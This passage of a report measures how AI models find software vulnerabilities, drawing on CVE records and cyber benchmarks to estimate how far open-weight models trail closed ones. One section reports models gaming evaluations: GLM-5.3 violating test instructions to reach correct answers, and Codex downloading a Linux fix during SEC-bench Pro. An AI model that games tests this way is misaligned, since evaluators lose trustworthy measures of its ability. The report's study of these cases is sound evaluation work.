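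So either much of the growth has other causes, or people who use AI have become far less likely to say so. Both are probably true to some extent. Records that credit AI account for fewer than 5% of the 50,111 extra records, and Lbath and colleagues don't estimate how many of the rest involved AI. Two thirds of the increase came from six of the organisations that issue CVE numbers: GitHub, VulnCheck, Oracle, the Linux kernel, Chrome and Microsoft. A change in how one of them assigns numbers could noticeably affect the total, but it couldn't explain the whole increase, because records rose for every type of flaw and about two thirds of the biggest issuers published more records.

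Records that vendors and projects issued for their own software rose 2.8 times, while those from third parties, such as researchers and bug bounty programmes, rose 1.6 times. Lbath and colleagues take this as a sign that code owners have gained the most from AI discovery so far. They may be right, but the issuer of a record is often not the finder, so some of the vendors' increase must come from outsiders. For example, curl issued the CVE number for Big Sleep's cookie flaw, and Google issued the numbers for the Chrome flaws that outside researchers found with Kimi K2.5.

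The rated severity of the flaws has also risen. Among a fixed set of issuers, the share of records rated Critical or High rose from 38% in 2023 to 42%, 46% and then 57% in the second half of 2026. Among bugs whose age is known, people also reported far more serious ones that were at least ten years old. Between July and October 2026, the monthly rate was somewhere from six to eleven times the 2025 rate. Most of that increase came from the general rise in records, and the bug's age is known for only 2 to 3% of records outside the Linux kernel.

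Records with an AI credit were about as likely to be rated Critical or High as other records from the same issuers. If the labelled AI finds are typical, AI is increasing the number of flaws found, but those flaws are no more serious than the ones people and fuzzers find.

The most striking change is that 70% of credits went to first-time finders, whose share had fallen every year from 2022 to 2025. Lbath and colleagues suggest that people without a track record can now find vulnerabilities because publicly available and open-weight models have become capable enough. However, a finder counts as new if no record since 2018 credits the same identity, so an experienced researcher using a new pseudonym would presumably count as new too. A newcomer can also open a free chatbot account more easily than run a large open-weight model, so the rise in new finders fits wider access to AI in general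 and is weak evidence of what open-weight models contributed.

### What an AI credit identifies

Lbath and colleagues count a CVE record as an AI find if its credit, or a list published by an AI laboratory or vendor, names a system based on a language model "or its operator". The lists can identify AI finds even when the CVE record doesn't mention AI.

The paper reasonably calls its count a lower bound. More than half of the 2026 records credit nobody, and people who do fill in the credit field need not mention their tools. Such credits also appear to be rare in advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which coordinates the disclosure of flaws found by outside researchers. In a sample of 1,417 of its advisories from 2016 to 2026, no credit named an AI system. That is unsurprising for most of them, given their age, but the latest were published when AI tools were widely used.

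The words "or its operator" could also make the count too high. If an AI security company's staff found a flaw by hand and the credit named only the company, the method could count it as an AI find. Such errors are probably much rarer than the AI finds the method misses, since only a few dozen organisations account for the records with an AI credit each quarter.

The credits themselves vary in what they name.

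| Record | Credit | What the credit names | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-9086, curl | Google Big Sleep | A company and its product | Never named |
| CVE-2026-12158, a WordPress plugin | Chloe Chamberland PRISM | A person and a product | Not in the credit |
| CVE-2026-5280, Chrome | heapracer | A pseudonym | Kimi K2.5, according to a research paper |

The second record, as copied by CIRCL, Luxembourg's incident response centre, is hard to classify because a reader can't tell from the credit whether PRISM uses a language model or, if it does, whose model it is. PRISM belongs to the WordPress security company Wordfence, and Wordfence (2026) reports that PRISM detected a backdoor in another plugin within two hours of the backdoor being added.

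The third is the most problematic for measuring the lag, because a count of vulnerabilities found by AI would include it only if someone matched its CVE number to the paper.

Lbath and colleagues do not break down the 2,290 records by model, or even into closed and open-weight models. The credits alone don't give enough information to do this, so a researcher would have to search, record by record, for a blog post or paper that names the model. For a vulnerability like the one Big Sleep found in curl, they would find none.

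### What maintainers know about the model

An ordinary vulnerability report gives the maintainer a description of the flaw, the sender's name, and perhaps a proof of concept. Unless the sender also names the model, the maintainer has to guess which one was used.

The quality of vulnerability reports sent to curl improved greatly within about a year. Lbath and colleagues report that about 5% of them turned out to be real in 2025, which means reading about 20 reports for each real vulnerability. That figure appears to cover all the reports curl received, not only those written with AI. Daniel Stenberg complained in 2025 about worthless AI reports, but by October 2026 he was describing a high volume of good ones, mostly about flaws of low or medium severity.

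There is no 2026 percentage to compare with the 5%. curl also ended its bug bounty in January 2026, which removed one incentive to send careless reports. Better models probably also account for much of the improvement. But Stenberg would have seen much the same improvement whether reporters had moved to better closed models, better open-weight models or better harnesses.

wolfSSL, the encryption library, is at the other extreme, with 97% of reports confirmed. The figure comes from a wolfSSL post about its part in an Anthropic security initiative, so the reports presumably came from Claude models and the maintainers knew it. This is the one case of the four where a project can say with some confidence that a closed model was responsible for a whole group of finds. Even then, knowing the company doesn't settle which version of Claude found which flaw.

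The two percentages come from different kinds of reporters, so they don't measure progress from 2025 to 2026. Anyone could write to curl, including people who hoped for a bounty and had checked nothing. The wolfSSL figure covers reports connected with a programme run by the model's developer, which has a strong incentive to send good ones. An open-weight model might do as well as Claude did at wolfSSL if people used it carefully, and careless users of a closed model could do as badly as the people who wrote to curl.

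The Linux kernel's developers ask people to treat bugs found with a language model as already public, so they want to know whether a finder used one, but they don't need to know which. The rule gives finders who want a private fix a reason to hide that they used a model. Nobody has measured how often finders do this.

The kernel also shows why a low fix rate is poor evidence against AI reports. From 2019 to 2023, before language models were finding many flaws, the automated fuzzing service syzbot sent kernel developers 8,387 reports, and they fixed 26% of them within 90 days. By that standard, the fix rates for the bulk reports from Anthropic's reviewers and from Patch the Planet are normal.

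Chrome is unusual because Google makes both the browser and some of the systems that search it for flaws. When Big Sleep finds a flaw, Google can check its own logs to see which model was used, though it may never publish that information. For outside reports, Google relies on the sender to identify the model, as other maintainers do.

Chrome has fixed flaws from reports that name an AI system in a median of 16 to 26 days, against 36 to 45 days for external reports in 2026. AI reports may be easier to act on, perhaps because they come with a reliable proof of concept. But the comparison depends on reports being labelled correctly. The flaws that Kimi K2.5 found were credited to a person, so they count as ordinary external reports unless Lbath and colleagues identified them some other way.

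### CVE-2026-124251

One record from the autumn of 2026 comes with the finder's own account. In *I’ve never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026) describes finding a flaw in a WordPress plugin in six hours with two free AI models. Otto is a CyberScoop reporter with a working knowledge of the security industry but no coding experience.

Otto didn't know this field well enough to pick a target and began by asking Google's Gemini Flash 3.8 to suggest one. It suggested plugins, which add features to websites that run on WordPress, and particularly plugins that manage files. WordPress was already dealing with a surge of AI-driven vulnerability reports, the subject of Wrigley's (2026) podcast *Rudy Faile on How WordPress Is Fighting Exploding AI-Driven Vulnerabilities*. Otto wanted a plugin that people used and maintained, but that thousands of experts hadn't already searched,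 and chose WPIDE. It lets a site's administrators edit files and run code on the server from their browser, and more than 40,000 sites have it installed.

Otto then followed the AI's instructions to install the plugin, open its folder in a code editor and search for the places where it receives requests from a browser. The search returned many results that Otto did not understand. The AI explained that WordPress uses a token called a nonce to check that a request came from the right page.

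The flaw was in that check. In a cross-site request forgery, an attacker gets a logged-in administrator's browser to send a request that the administrator never intended. Normally this might change a setting, but in a plugin made to run code, it can let the attacker run code on the server. According to Otto's technical report, *WPIDE ≤ 3.6.4* (2026), the developers' patch for an earlier flaw of this kind was incomplete. Version 3.6.5 completed the fix.

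An earlier record may describe the original flaw. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-57766* (2026) lists a cross-site request forgery that affects versions of the same plugin up to 3.5.6. It was published on 2 July 2026 with a score of 8.8 out of 10. The flaw Otto found affects versions from 3.6.0, which is consistent with a connection between the two but doesn't prove one. If they are connected, Otto and the AI found the kind of leftover mistake that Big Sleep's team looked for in SQLite, which is easier to find than a flaw in code with no known earlier problems.

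Otto sent the report to Patchstack, a WordPress security company, which validated it within 24 hours. The flaw then got its CVE number. The steps Otto describes are A1 on the scale that Lbath and colleagues use, meaning that the model gave advice and the person did the work. The vulnerability is still real, and Otto would almost certainly not have found it alone.

Gemini Flash 3.8 is one of Google's closed models, free to use on Google's terms. Otto describes both models as "freely available", but people use that phrase both for chatbots that cost nothing and for models that anyone can download, so the description doesn't establish whether the second model was open-weight. The find therefore belongs at least partly to the closed models, and the fact that the tools were free doesn't make it an open-weight find.

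The CVE record can't settle the question the way the article can, because the format has fields for a finder's name and a tool but no separate field for what the tool did or whether its weights were public. If the credit follows the common pattern and names only the person, Otto appears in the catalogue like any other first-time finder, and a count of AI credits would miss the flaw unless whoever compiled it had read the CyberScoop article.

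Even a finder's own account can leave the model's part unclear. In July 2026 the security company Searchlight Cyber published a post about a critical flaw in WordPress itself. The full title of the post, Kues (2026), *Exploit brokers pay $500,000 for a WordPress RCE*, credits the find to the closed model GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and $25. On the same day, Poireault (2026), *Researchers Build WordPress Exploit Using OpenAI's GPT*, reported that a researcher had discovered the flaw and used the model to develop an exploit. Finding a flaw and exploiting one are different abilities, so anyone dating the first case of each would need to know which the model did. Kues's title is the better guide because Kues is closer to the facts, but it is weaker evidence than a log of the model's work would be.

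### How much open-weight use the records could hide

Of the CVE records from the first ten months of 2026, 2,290 credit AI and 87,459 do not. People could have used an open-weight model to find any number of the uncredited flaws. If they did so for 5% of them, that would be about 4,400 flaws, nearly twice the number credited to AI, and the published counts would not include them.

At the low end, the open-weight finds described earlier, excluding those in Z.ai's ledger, had about seven CVE numbers in total when their finders reported them, six from Chrome and one from POVGen. The catalogue therefore leaves a range from a handful to tens of thousands, which is too wide to be a useful estimate.

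The gaps probably affect closed and open models differently. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI run large discovery programmes, want credit for the results and publish lists of them, which Lbath and colleagues use as one way to recognise AI finds. A researcher who runs DeepSeek at home has no such programme. Z.ai is the exception, and as its embargoes end, its ledger could add many labelled finds by GLM models at once. Until then, the labelled records almost certainly make closed models look more dominant than they are.

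How much more can't be determined, because users of closed models leave out the label too. Most newcomers probably start with a free chatbot, as Otto did, and the best closed models find several times as many flaws as the best open-weight ones under equal conditions. But some closed models refuse security work, which gives researchers who are repeatedly refused a good reason to download an open-weight model. Open-weight models probably account for some of the unlabelled finds, but not most of them.

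Closed and open-weight models also differ in who can see how they are used, and no change in habits would remove that difference. The developer of a closed model can see the requests people send to it, so it could in principle check whether its model helped to find a certain flaw. When people run an open-weight model on their own computers, nobody else has a log, so others can't learn that the model helped unless those people mention it.

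This also limits what can be inferred from the quiet since GLM-5.3 came out. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) quotes an earlier post of his, which argued that the model had reached the level of Claude Mythos Preview and that, more than a month after its weights were released, there was little public evidence that much had changed. By the end of October, after a run of serious vulnerability disclosures, Lambert largely stood by this but admitted he was nervous about it. The argument is reasonable for large-scale disruption, which people would notice whatever the attackers were using. It doesn't work for vulnerability discovery, because the records could look the same whether GLM-5.3 was used heavily or not at all.

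The data on attacks don't help much either. Lbath and colleagues found that the median time from a CVE record to its listing in the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws has been between 2 and 5 days every year since 2022. But their 2026 figure covers only records published up to mid-July, a month before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3.

Missing labels can make the measured lag too long or too short. If an open-weight model found a vulnerability before March 2026 but the record doesn't label it as an AI discovery, T_open is earlier than the Chrome reports suggest and the true lag is shorter. The true lag is longer if a closed model made an unlabelled discovery before the first documented one.

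### What a useful label would contain

Lbath and colleagues recommend that CVE records name the tool that found the flaw. That would help to count AI finds, but it isn't enough to compare closed and open-weight models. The curl record already names Big Sleep, for example, but outsiders still don't know which model Big Sleep was running.

The two best-described finds show what else a label would need.

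| | Chrome, CVE-2026-5280 | WPIDE, CVE-2026-124251 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Kimi K2.5 | Gemini Flash 3.8 and a second free model |
| Weights public at the time | Yes | No for Gemini |
| Harness | AgentFlow | None at first; Otto searched the code by hand |
| What the model did | Designed the search and carried it out | Suggested the type of target and explained what to look for |
| What people did | Chose Chrome and the scoring rule | Chose the plugin, followed the steps and sent the report |
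| Date | Reported 11 March 2026 | October or November 2026 |

The label must give the exact version of the model, because "Gemini" and "Claude" each cover models that differ enormously in ability. If someone has fine-tuned a model, as Nong and Cai did for POVGen, the label should include both the original model and the fact that it was fine-tuned. It should also show whether the weights were public on the day the vulnerability was found. GLM-5.3's weights were not public for anything it found before its launch.

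A checkbox marked "AI" isn't enough to describe the model's part, as Otto's case and the Searchlight Cyber flaw both show. The six levels that Lbath and colleagues use would be enough for most purposes. When several models are involved, the description should list what each one did. Otherwise, if an open-weight model sorted the files and a closed model found the flaw, the find could be counted as evidence for either kind of model.

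Most of this could go into the existing credits field and the advisory without changing the CVE format. Getting people to fill it in is harder. The kernel's rule shows that disclosing AI use can put a finder at a disadvantage while the flaw is still secret, and a company may not want competitors to know which model it relies on. Issuers can amend a record after publication, so a finder could avoid the first problem by reporting the flaw as usual and naming the model once the fix is out, when that information no longer affects how anyone handles the report.

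## Lag estimates from cyber benchmarks

Several organisations have given the same tests to successive generations of closed models, so their results, unlike DeepBinary's, can show when closed models performed about as well as today's open-weight ones. Most of the resulting estimates put the open-weight models of 2026 four to eight months behind closed models. Most of the tests measure whether a model can exploit a known flaw or break into a practice network, which takes some but not all of the skills needed to find new flaws.

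### How a score becomes a number of months

The benchmark lag is the time between a closed model's release and the release of the first open-weight model that matches its score. Testers usually take a new open-weight model, find the earliest closed model that did as well, and subtract its release date from the open model's.

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 is the best-documented example. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) puts the model's cyber ability level with that of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, so the lag is about four months.

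The two models have often taken different tests. CAISI deals with this through item response theory, a method that exam boards use to compare students who answered different questions. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model's chance of solving the task is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the recorded results. On its scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 200 points stronger should solve it 76% of the time, and one 400 points stronger 91%.

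A single ability score can hide large differences between skills. CAISI's two current cyber benchmarks are ExploitBench and CTF-Archive. In ExploitBench, a model receives a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine, along with its patch, and builds the most powerful attack it can. In CTF-Archive, a set of capture-the-flag puzzles, a model breaks into a small target to retrieve hidden text. GPT-5.5 beat Claude Mythos Preview on the puzzles, 70.5% to 65.6%, but scored lower on ExploitBench, 40.7% to 57.2%. GLM-5.2 was well behind both, with 39.3% on the puzzles and 21.4% on ExploitBench.

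Some testers compare an open-weight model with a trend line through closed models' scores instead of with a single closed model. The line smooths out lucky results, but it can give a very different lag when closed models improve suddenly. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates that Mythos Preview, released to partners in April 2026, was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. An open-weight model that exactly matched Mythos Preview in August would be four months behind it but three months ahead of the trend line.

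Luck also affects the dates, because the first model to pass a given score has often had a slightly lucky run, as *How far behind are open models?* points out. Testers usually run more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances to pass early and makes the lag look longer than it is. The same post notes that it is unclear which period a lag describes. DeepSeek R1 matched OpenAI's o1-preview 4.3 months after o1-preview came out in September 2024, but that could be the lag as of that September or as of R1's release the following January.

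### Why GLM-5.2 has two lags

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' cyber abilities since 2023. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with earlier closed models on two kinds of test.

One benchmark was a set of 70 short tasks in areas such as vulnerability research, web exploitation and cryptography. The 18 easiest are tasks a data analyst might manage, and the 8 hardest need more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

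The other kind was the cyber range, a simulated network that the model has to attack without help. The range that AISI describes most fully, "The Last Ones", has about 20 computers and a 32-step attack route, which AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Models normally had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each.

| Open-weight model | Short tasks | "The Last Ones" |
|---|---|---|
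| GLM-5.2 | Level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released 4 months earlier | Level with Opus 4.5, released just under 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Level with Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Below Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

AISI summarises these results as a lag of 4 to 7 months, but DeepSeek V4-Pro's lag on the network test must be longer than 7 months, because the model did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the best closed models for cyber work.

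GLM-5.2's two lag estimates differ partly because one failure can matter more on the network test than on the short tasks. A model that fails one of the 70 short tasks can still solve the other 69, but each step of the network attack depends on the ones before it, so a single obstacle can end the attack. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the technical skill for the next step or had trouble sustaining a long plan.

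AISI reasonably gives the network results less weight because it has only a few ranges. But those results may be the better guide to how well a model can search a large codebase unattended, since that work, like the network tasks, is long and easy to derail. The short tasks are closer to checking one suspicious function.

Open-weight models released from January to September 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind in AISI's internal tests, so the lag seems to have narrowed. The evidence of narrowing comes mainly from GLM-5.2 and the short tasks, since V4-Pro's result on the network would have been unremarkable in 2025. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

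Still, AISI and CAISI both found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6 using different sets of tasks, so four months is a fairly solid estimate of that model's lag on short, well-defined cyber problems.

### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 together in July 2026, shortly before the planned release of its weights. They found that it was better than GLM-5.2 but well behind the best closed models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

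| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Not given as one figure |
| Flaws exploited to run any code the attacker chose, of 41 | Not given | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in "The Last Ones", of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten runs, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven of theirs. The institutes did not convert these results into a lag in months. Their overall ability score for Kimi K3 came from ExploitBench alone, so it was less certain than the other models' scores.

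The same model can score differently from one test to the next. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's evaluation earlier that month and 24% in the joint assessment. Even a difference this small could change which closed model GLM-5.2 is judged to match.

According to Lbath and colleagues, CAISI's September assessment placed GLM-5.3 about four months behind the best American models, the same lag as for GLM-5.2. GLM-5.3 was much stronger than GLM-5.2, but it didn't narrow the gap because it came out two months later and the closed models of April were much stronger than those of February.

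GLM-5.3 also came close to Mythos Preview in Anthropic's own test. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compares how well the two models build complete exploits, but not how well they discover vulnerabilities. On a benchmark of browser-engine flaws, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 12% of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 14%. If both models made 410 attempts, a difference of two percentage points could easily be due to chance.

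Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated a longer lag. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored highest of any open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index, and that the best closed models had reached that level six to seven months earlier. GLM-5.3 was released in August, so by Epoch's estimate closed models reached its level in January or February, whereas by CAISI's they reached it in April.

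The jump in April could explain most of this disagreement, because a small difference in score can add two months to the estimated lag. If GLM-5.3 scores level with Mythos Preview on one test, its lag is four months. If it scores slightly lower on another, the closest closed models may be those from February, which makes the lag six months.

The choice of tests also affects the lag estimate. In June, the index combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well models build exploits. Epoch AI took some of the scores from OpenAI's reports on its internal network simulations and from a private test by the security company XBOW. Few outsiders can run an open-weight model on tests like these, so GLM-5.3's position probably depends on fewer results than a leading closed model's.

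### Fitting one lag to many tests

Lbath and colleagues estimated a single lag from twelve security benchmarks. They used 104 scores from 2024 onwards, each of which was a new best among closed or open-weight models when it appeared. The fit has this form:

score = a + g × (t − L × w)

Here t is the model's release date, g is the rate at which scores rise, and a is each benchmark's own starting level. The value of w is 1 for an open-weight model and 0 for a closed one, so L is how many months the open-weight line trails the closed one. The best-fit value of L was 7.6 months, with a 95% interval of 5.4 to 10.0.

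That interval excludes CAISI's four months, but the estimates don't necessarily conflict. The fit assumes that the lag stayed the same from 2024 to 2026 and that open and closed models improved at the same rate. If the lag shrank, as AISI's tests suggest, an estimate for the whole period should be longer than the current lag. The 7.6 months therefore describes the lag over the past two and a half years better than it describes GLM-5.3's lag.

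Lyptus Research used a different measure, the time horizon, which is based on how long a task takes a human expert. The Decoder reports that its study of 291 tasks put open models about 5.7 months behind. Since 2024, the time horizon of the leading models had also doubled every 5.7 months. On that trend:

lag = 5.7 months × log₂(closed model's horizon ÷ open model's horizon)

A lag of 5.7 months therefore means the open models could handle tasks about half as long as closed models could. In the same study, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when its budget was raised from 2 million to 10 million tokens. By the formula, that increase equals ten months of progress, so giving one model a larger budget than another could create or erase the entire lag.

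| Estimate | Open-weight models | Compared with | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2025 | Releases from January to September 2025 | Best closed models | 6 to 10 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Several | Closed models' time horizons | 5.7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Individual closed models | 4 to 7 months, and more for V4-Pro on the network |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
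| CAISI, September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Best American models | About 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Closed models on Epoch's index | 6 to 7 months |
| Lbath and colleagues, November 2026 | Record scores since 2024 | Closed models' record scores | 7.6 months (5.4 to 10.0) |

These seven estimates share some models and tests, so they aren't independent, and averaging them would give a false impression of precision.

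### Saturated tests

A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is more capable. Open-weight models can then catch up on the test while remaining well behind on harder tasks.

CyberGym's main benchmark gives a model a description of one of 1,507 old vulnerabilities, and the model must produce an input that triggers it. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports a score of 84.5% for GLM-5.3 and 83.8% for Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June. Those scores alone would suggest a lag of about two months, but GLM-5.3 found 13 bugs in the Windows kernel, compared with 116 for GPT-6 Sol.

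Epoch AI had already judged the benchmark to be nearly saturated in June. It found that about 5% of the descriptions were too vague to identify the flaw, which would limit scores to about 95%, and suspected that the real limit was lower. The instructions also don't make it very clear that the model must trigger the described flaw rather than another one. Leading models can crash the program more than 95% of the time if any flaw counts, so the last few percentage points may depend on how a model interprets the instructions.

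CyberGym gives models a description of the flaw, so they don't have to discover it, although GLM-5.3's model card presents the benchmark as a test of vulnerability discovery. In June, Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding vulnerabilities in source code. It concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly better at building exploits, but that its advantage in finding flaws on a fixed budget was much less certain. If the closed models' jump in April was mainly in exploitation, a lag measured on exploits may be a poor estimate of the lag in discovery.

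### Training for the tests

Developers can also train a model on tasks that resemble the tests. Axios reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically on practice cyber tasks. In the model card, Z.ai calls the cyber ability "emergent" and says it developed faster than expected. Both accounts could be true if Z.ai meant to improve the model's security skills and they improved more than it expected.

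Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, more than double GLM-5.2's score. The two models share the same base model, so all the improvement came from later training. In an outside evaluation, Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that GLM-5.3's ability to develop exploits was more than twice GLM-5.2's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

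Training a model to build exploits is legitimate and should make it better at building real ones. The lag estimate is misleading only if this training improves test scores more than it improves real work. Two months of further training on the same base model changed GLM-5.3's exploit scores dramatically, so a short lag on one skill may reflect where a developer put its effort more than how advanced the model is overall.

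Models can also get some answers right by breaking the rules of the test. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, describes tests by the security company Irregular in which the model violated its instructions, and separate tests in which it completed multistage attacks. OpenAI's Codex also broke the rules during SEC-bench Pro, when it downloaded the fix for a Linux flaw. Testers need to read the logs of both open-weight and closed models before comparing their scores.

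### Tuning and cost

AISI thinks it slightly underestimated open-weight models because it did not look for the prompts or tools that would suit each one best. The underestimate could be larger for finding vulnerabilities, since a better harness helped the open-weight models much more than it helped GPT-5.5 in the tests on Conduit.

CAISI took some precautions against unfair comparisons. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers with the settings Z.ai recommends, and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check for mistakes. It also tested the latest closed models with their outer layer of safeguards switched off, so refusals were less likely to lower their scores. Ordinary users can't switch those safeguards off, so they may find the closed models less far ahead in security work than CAISI did.

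Runs with the same token limit can differ widely in price. At list prices, a full run on AISI's network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A defender could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, but this would help only if some runs got past the step where V4-Pro usually stalls.

### Models that the public can't use

Estimates of benchmark lag normally count from the date a company releases or announces a closed model, but the company has the model before then. Epoch AI lists scores for an early internal version of Mythos Preview that was much weaker than the one partners received in April. If Anthropic had a version as strong as April's in, say, February, its real lead over open-weight developers was two months longer than the lag calculated from release dates.

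AI companies may also have stronger models that no outsider has tested. For example, the agents that broke into other organisations' systems in July 2026 were still under evaluation at OpenAI. A benchmark can show when open-weight models matched the best closed model that testers could run, but that may not have been the best closed model at the time.

The end date is also a choice, because Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.3's weights two weeks after announcing the model. The lag from the launch of Mythos Preview is 4.2 months to the announcement and about 4.7 months to the planned release. As with the finds in Z.ai's ledger, the release of the weights is the better date for measuring how long defenders had. For comparing the laboratories' technical progress, the better dates would be when each finished training its model, but neither company has to publish those.

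### General ability and private tests

Epoch AI also measures the lag in general ability. In October 2025, it put the best open-weight models an average of three months behind, or about 7 points on its capabilities index. By May 2026, its estimate had risen to four months and 8 points.

How many months a gap on the index represents depends on how quickly closed models from all companies were improving at the time. The 8-point gap is about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released around eight months apart.

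Epoch's figures suggest that open-weight models are further behind in cyber work than they are overall. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 suggest the opposite, with a cyber lag of four months and a general lag of six. The general estimate comes from matching the model's overall ability to that of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. The two organisations used different tests and models from different months, so there is no good basis yet for saying that open-weight models are especially weak or strong at cyber work.

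CAISI may estimate a longer general lag because some of its tests are private. Developers can train for public benchmarks, deliberately or by accident, so critics argue that these benchmarks understate how far open-weight models lag. CAISI's software engineering scores give this argument some support. SWE-bench Verified is a public set of real bugs to fix, while PortBench is an unpublished test in which a model rewrites a program in another language.

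| Model | Weights | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Closed | 89.6% | 80.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | Closed | 87.1% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 81.0% | 78.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 75.3% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 73.6% | 43.8% |

GLM-5.2 was 6 percentage points behind GPT-5.5 on the public test and 36 behind on the private one. Z.ai had said the model's coding ability was between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

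Factors other than training on public tests could also explain this. SWE-bench Verified is old and close to saturated, so models' scores on it are close together. The tests also demand different skills, and Opus 4.8, a closed model, went from 6 points ahead of GPT-5.5 on one test to 17 points behind on another.

It is also unclear how far the argument applies to cyber tests. Both of CAISI's current cyber benchmarks are public, but GLM-5.2 showed the same four-month lag on AISI's own suite of short tasks. The longer estimates come from less familiar or more demanding work. GLM-5.2 was almost seven months behind on AISI's network, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a new test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. For a long search through unfamiliar code, six or seven months is probably a safer assumption than four.

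## The lag dated from real finds, set against the benchmark lag

Benchmarks mostly put open-weight models four to eight months behind closed ones. Lbath and colleagues also estimated the lag from vulnerabilities found in real software, getting about 10 months for unattended agents whose reports are mostly valid and about 14 months for agents as reliable as an expert. They regard both figures as upper bounds, because a model may be able to find flaws long before anyone documents it doing so. The release dates of the models behind the 10-month figure give this argument little support, though it sounds plausible.

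### How the survey dates a find

Lbath and colleagues rate every result on scales of autonomy, correctness, access and evidence. The autonomy levels that matter most here are A3, where a person still gives some help, and A4, where the agent searches a given target alone.

| Scale | Levels, from lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| Correctness | Below the bar: most reports are wrong. Capable: most hold up. Expert: as many hold up as an expert's, or about 90%. Expert in audited code: the same, on code that experts and fuzzers had examined for years |
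| Access | Only inside the organisation that built the system. Selected partners, or customers who go through a sales team. Anyone who signs up. Open weights |
| Evidence | The developer's own account. An account with checkable details, such as advisories or logs. Confirmation by an independent party |

A system counts as reaching an autonomy level only if most of its reports are correct. The date comes from the first source that documents both the system's autonomy and the correctness of its reports on real software. AIxCC's planted flaws count only as benchmark evidence. A report on hundreds of finds is enough to set a date, but a handful of finds needs support from other results.

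XBOW's result doesn't count as publicly available, even though anyone could pay for the models it used, because access depends on the harness as well as the model. Any lag measured from XBOW therefore includes the time other people needed to build or release a comparable harness.

AI agents compiled the dates from a collection of more than 50,000 sources, and two of the authors checked all 128 steps in the final map. In an early trial, the authors agreed with the agents on the autonomy level in only 10 of 16 cases. They then spelled out their scoring rules, including the one about supporting results, and had the agents score everything again.

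### The dates for discovery

| Level and correctness | First system of any kind | First open-weight system | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2, capable | January 2024 | July 2024 | About 6 months |
| A3, capable | October 2024 | November 2025 | About 13 months |
| A4, capable | June 2025 (XBOW) | April 2026 (Kimi K2.5) | 9.9 months (7.8 to 15.9) |
| A4, expert | August 2025 (an agent for Android apps) | October 2026 (DeepSeek V4 Pro) | 13.7 months (at least 5.0) |
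| A4, expert in audited code | May 2026 (Mythos Preview) | None by 7 November 2026 | At least about 6 months |

Lbath and colleagues calculate the lag only for A4. The A2 and A3 figures are the differences between the months they list.

The ranges in brackets show how the lag changes when the earliest source at one end is dropped. They aren't confidence intervals. Without XBOW, the first capable system is the Android agent of August 2025, and the lag falls to 7.8 months. Without the Kimi K2.5 search, the next open-weight result is the DeepSeek study of October 2026, and the lag rises to 15.9 months. At expert level, dropping the Android agent moves the start to May 2026 and cuts the lag to 5.0 months. Dropping the DeepSeek study leaves no open-weight result at that level, so the range has no upper end.

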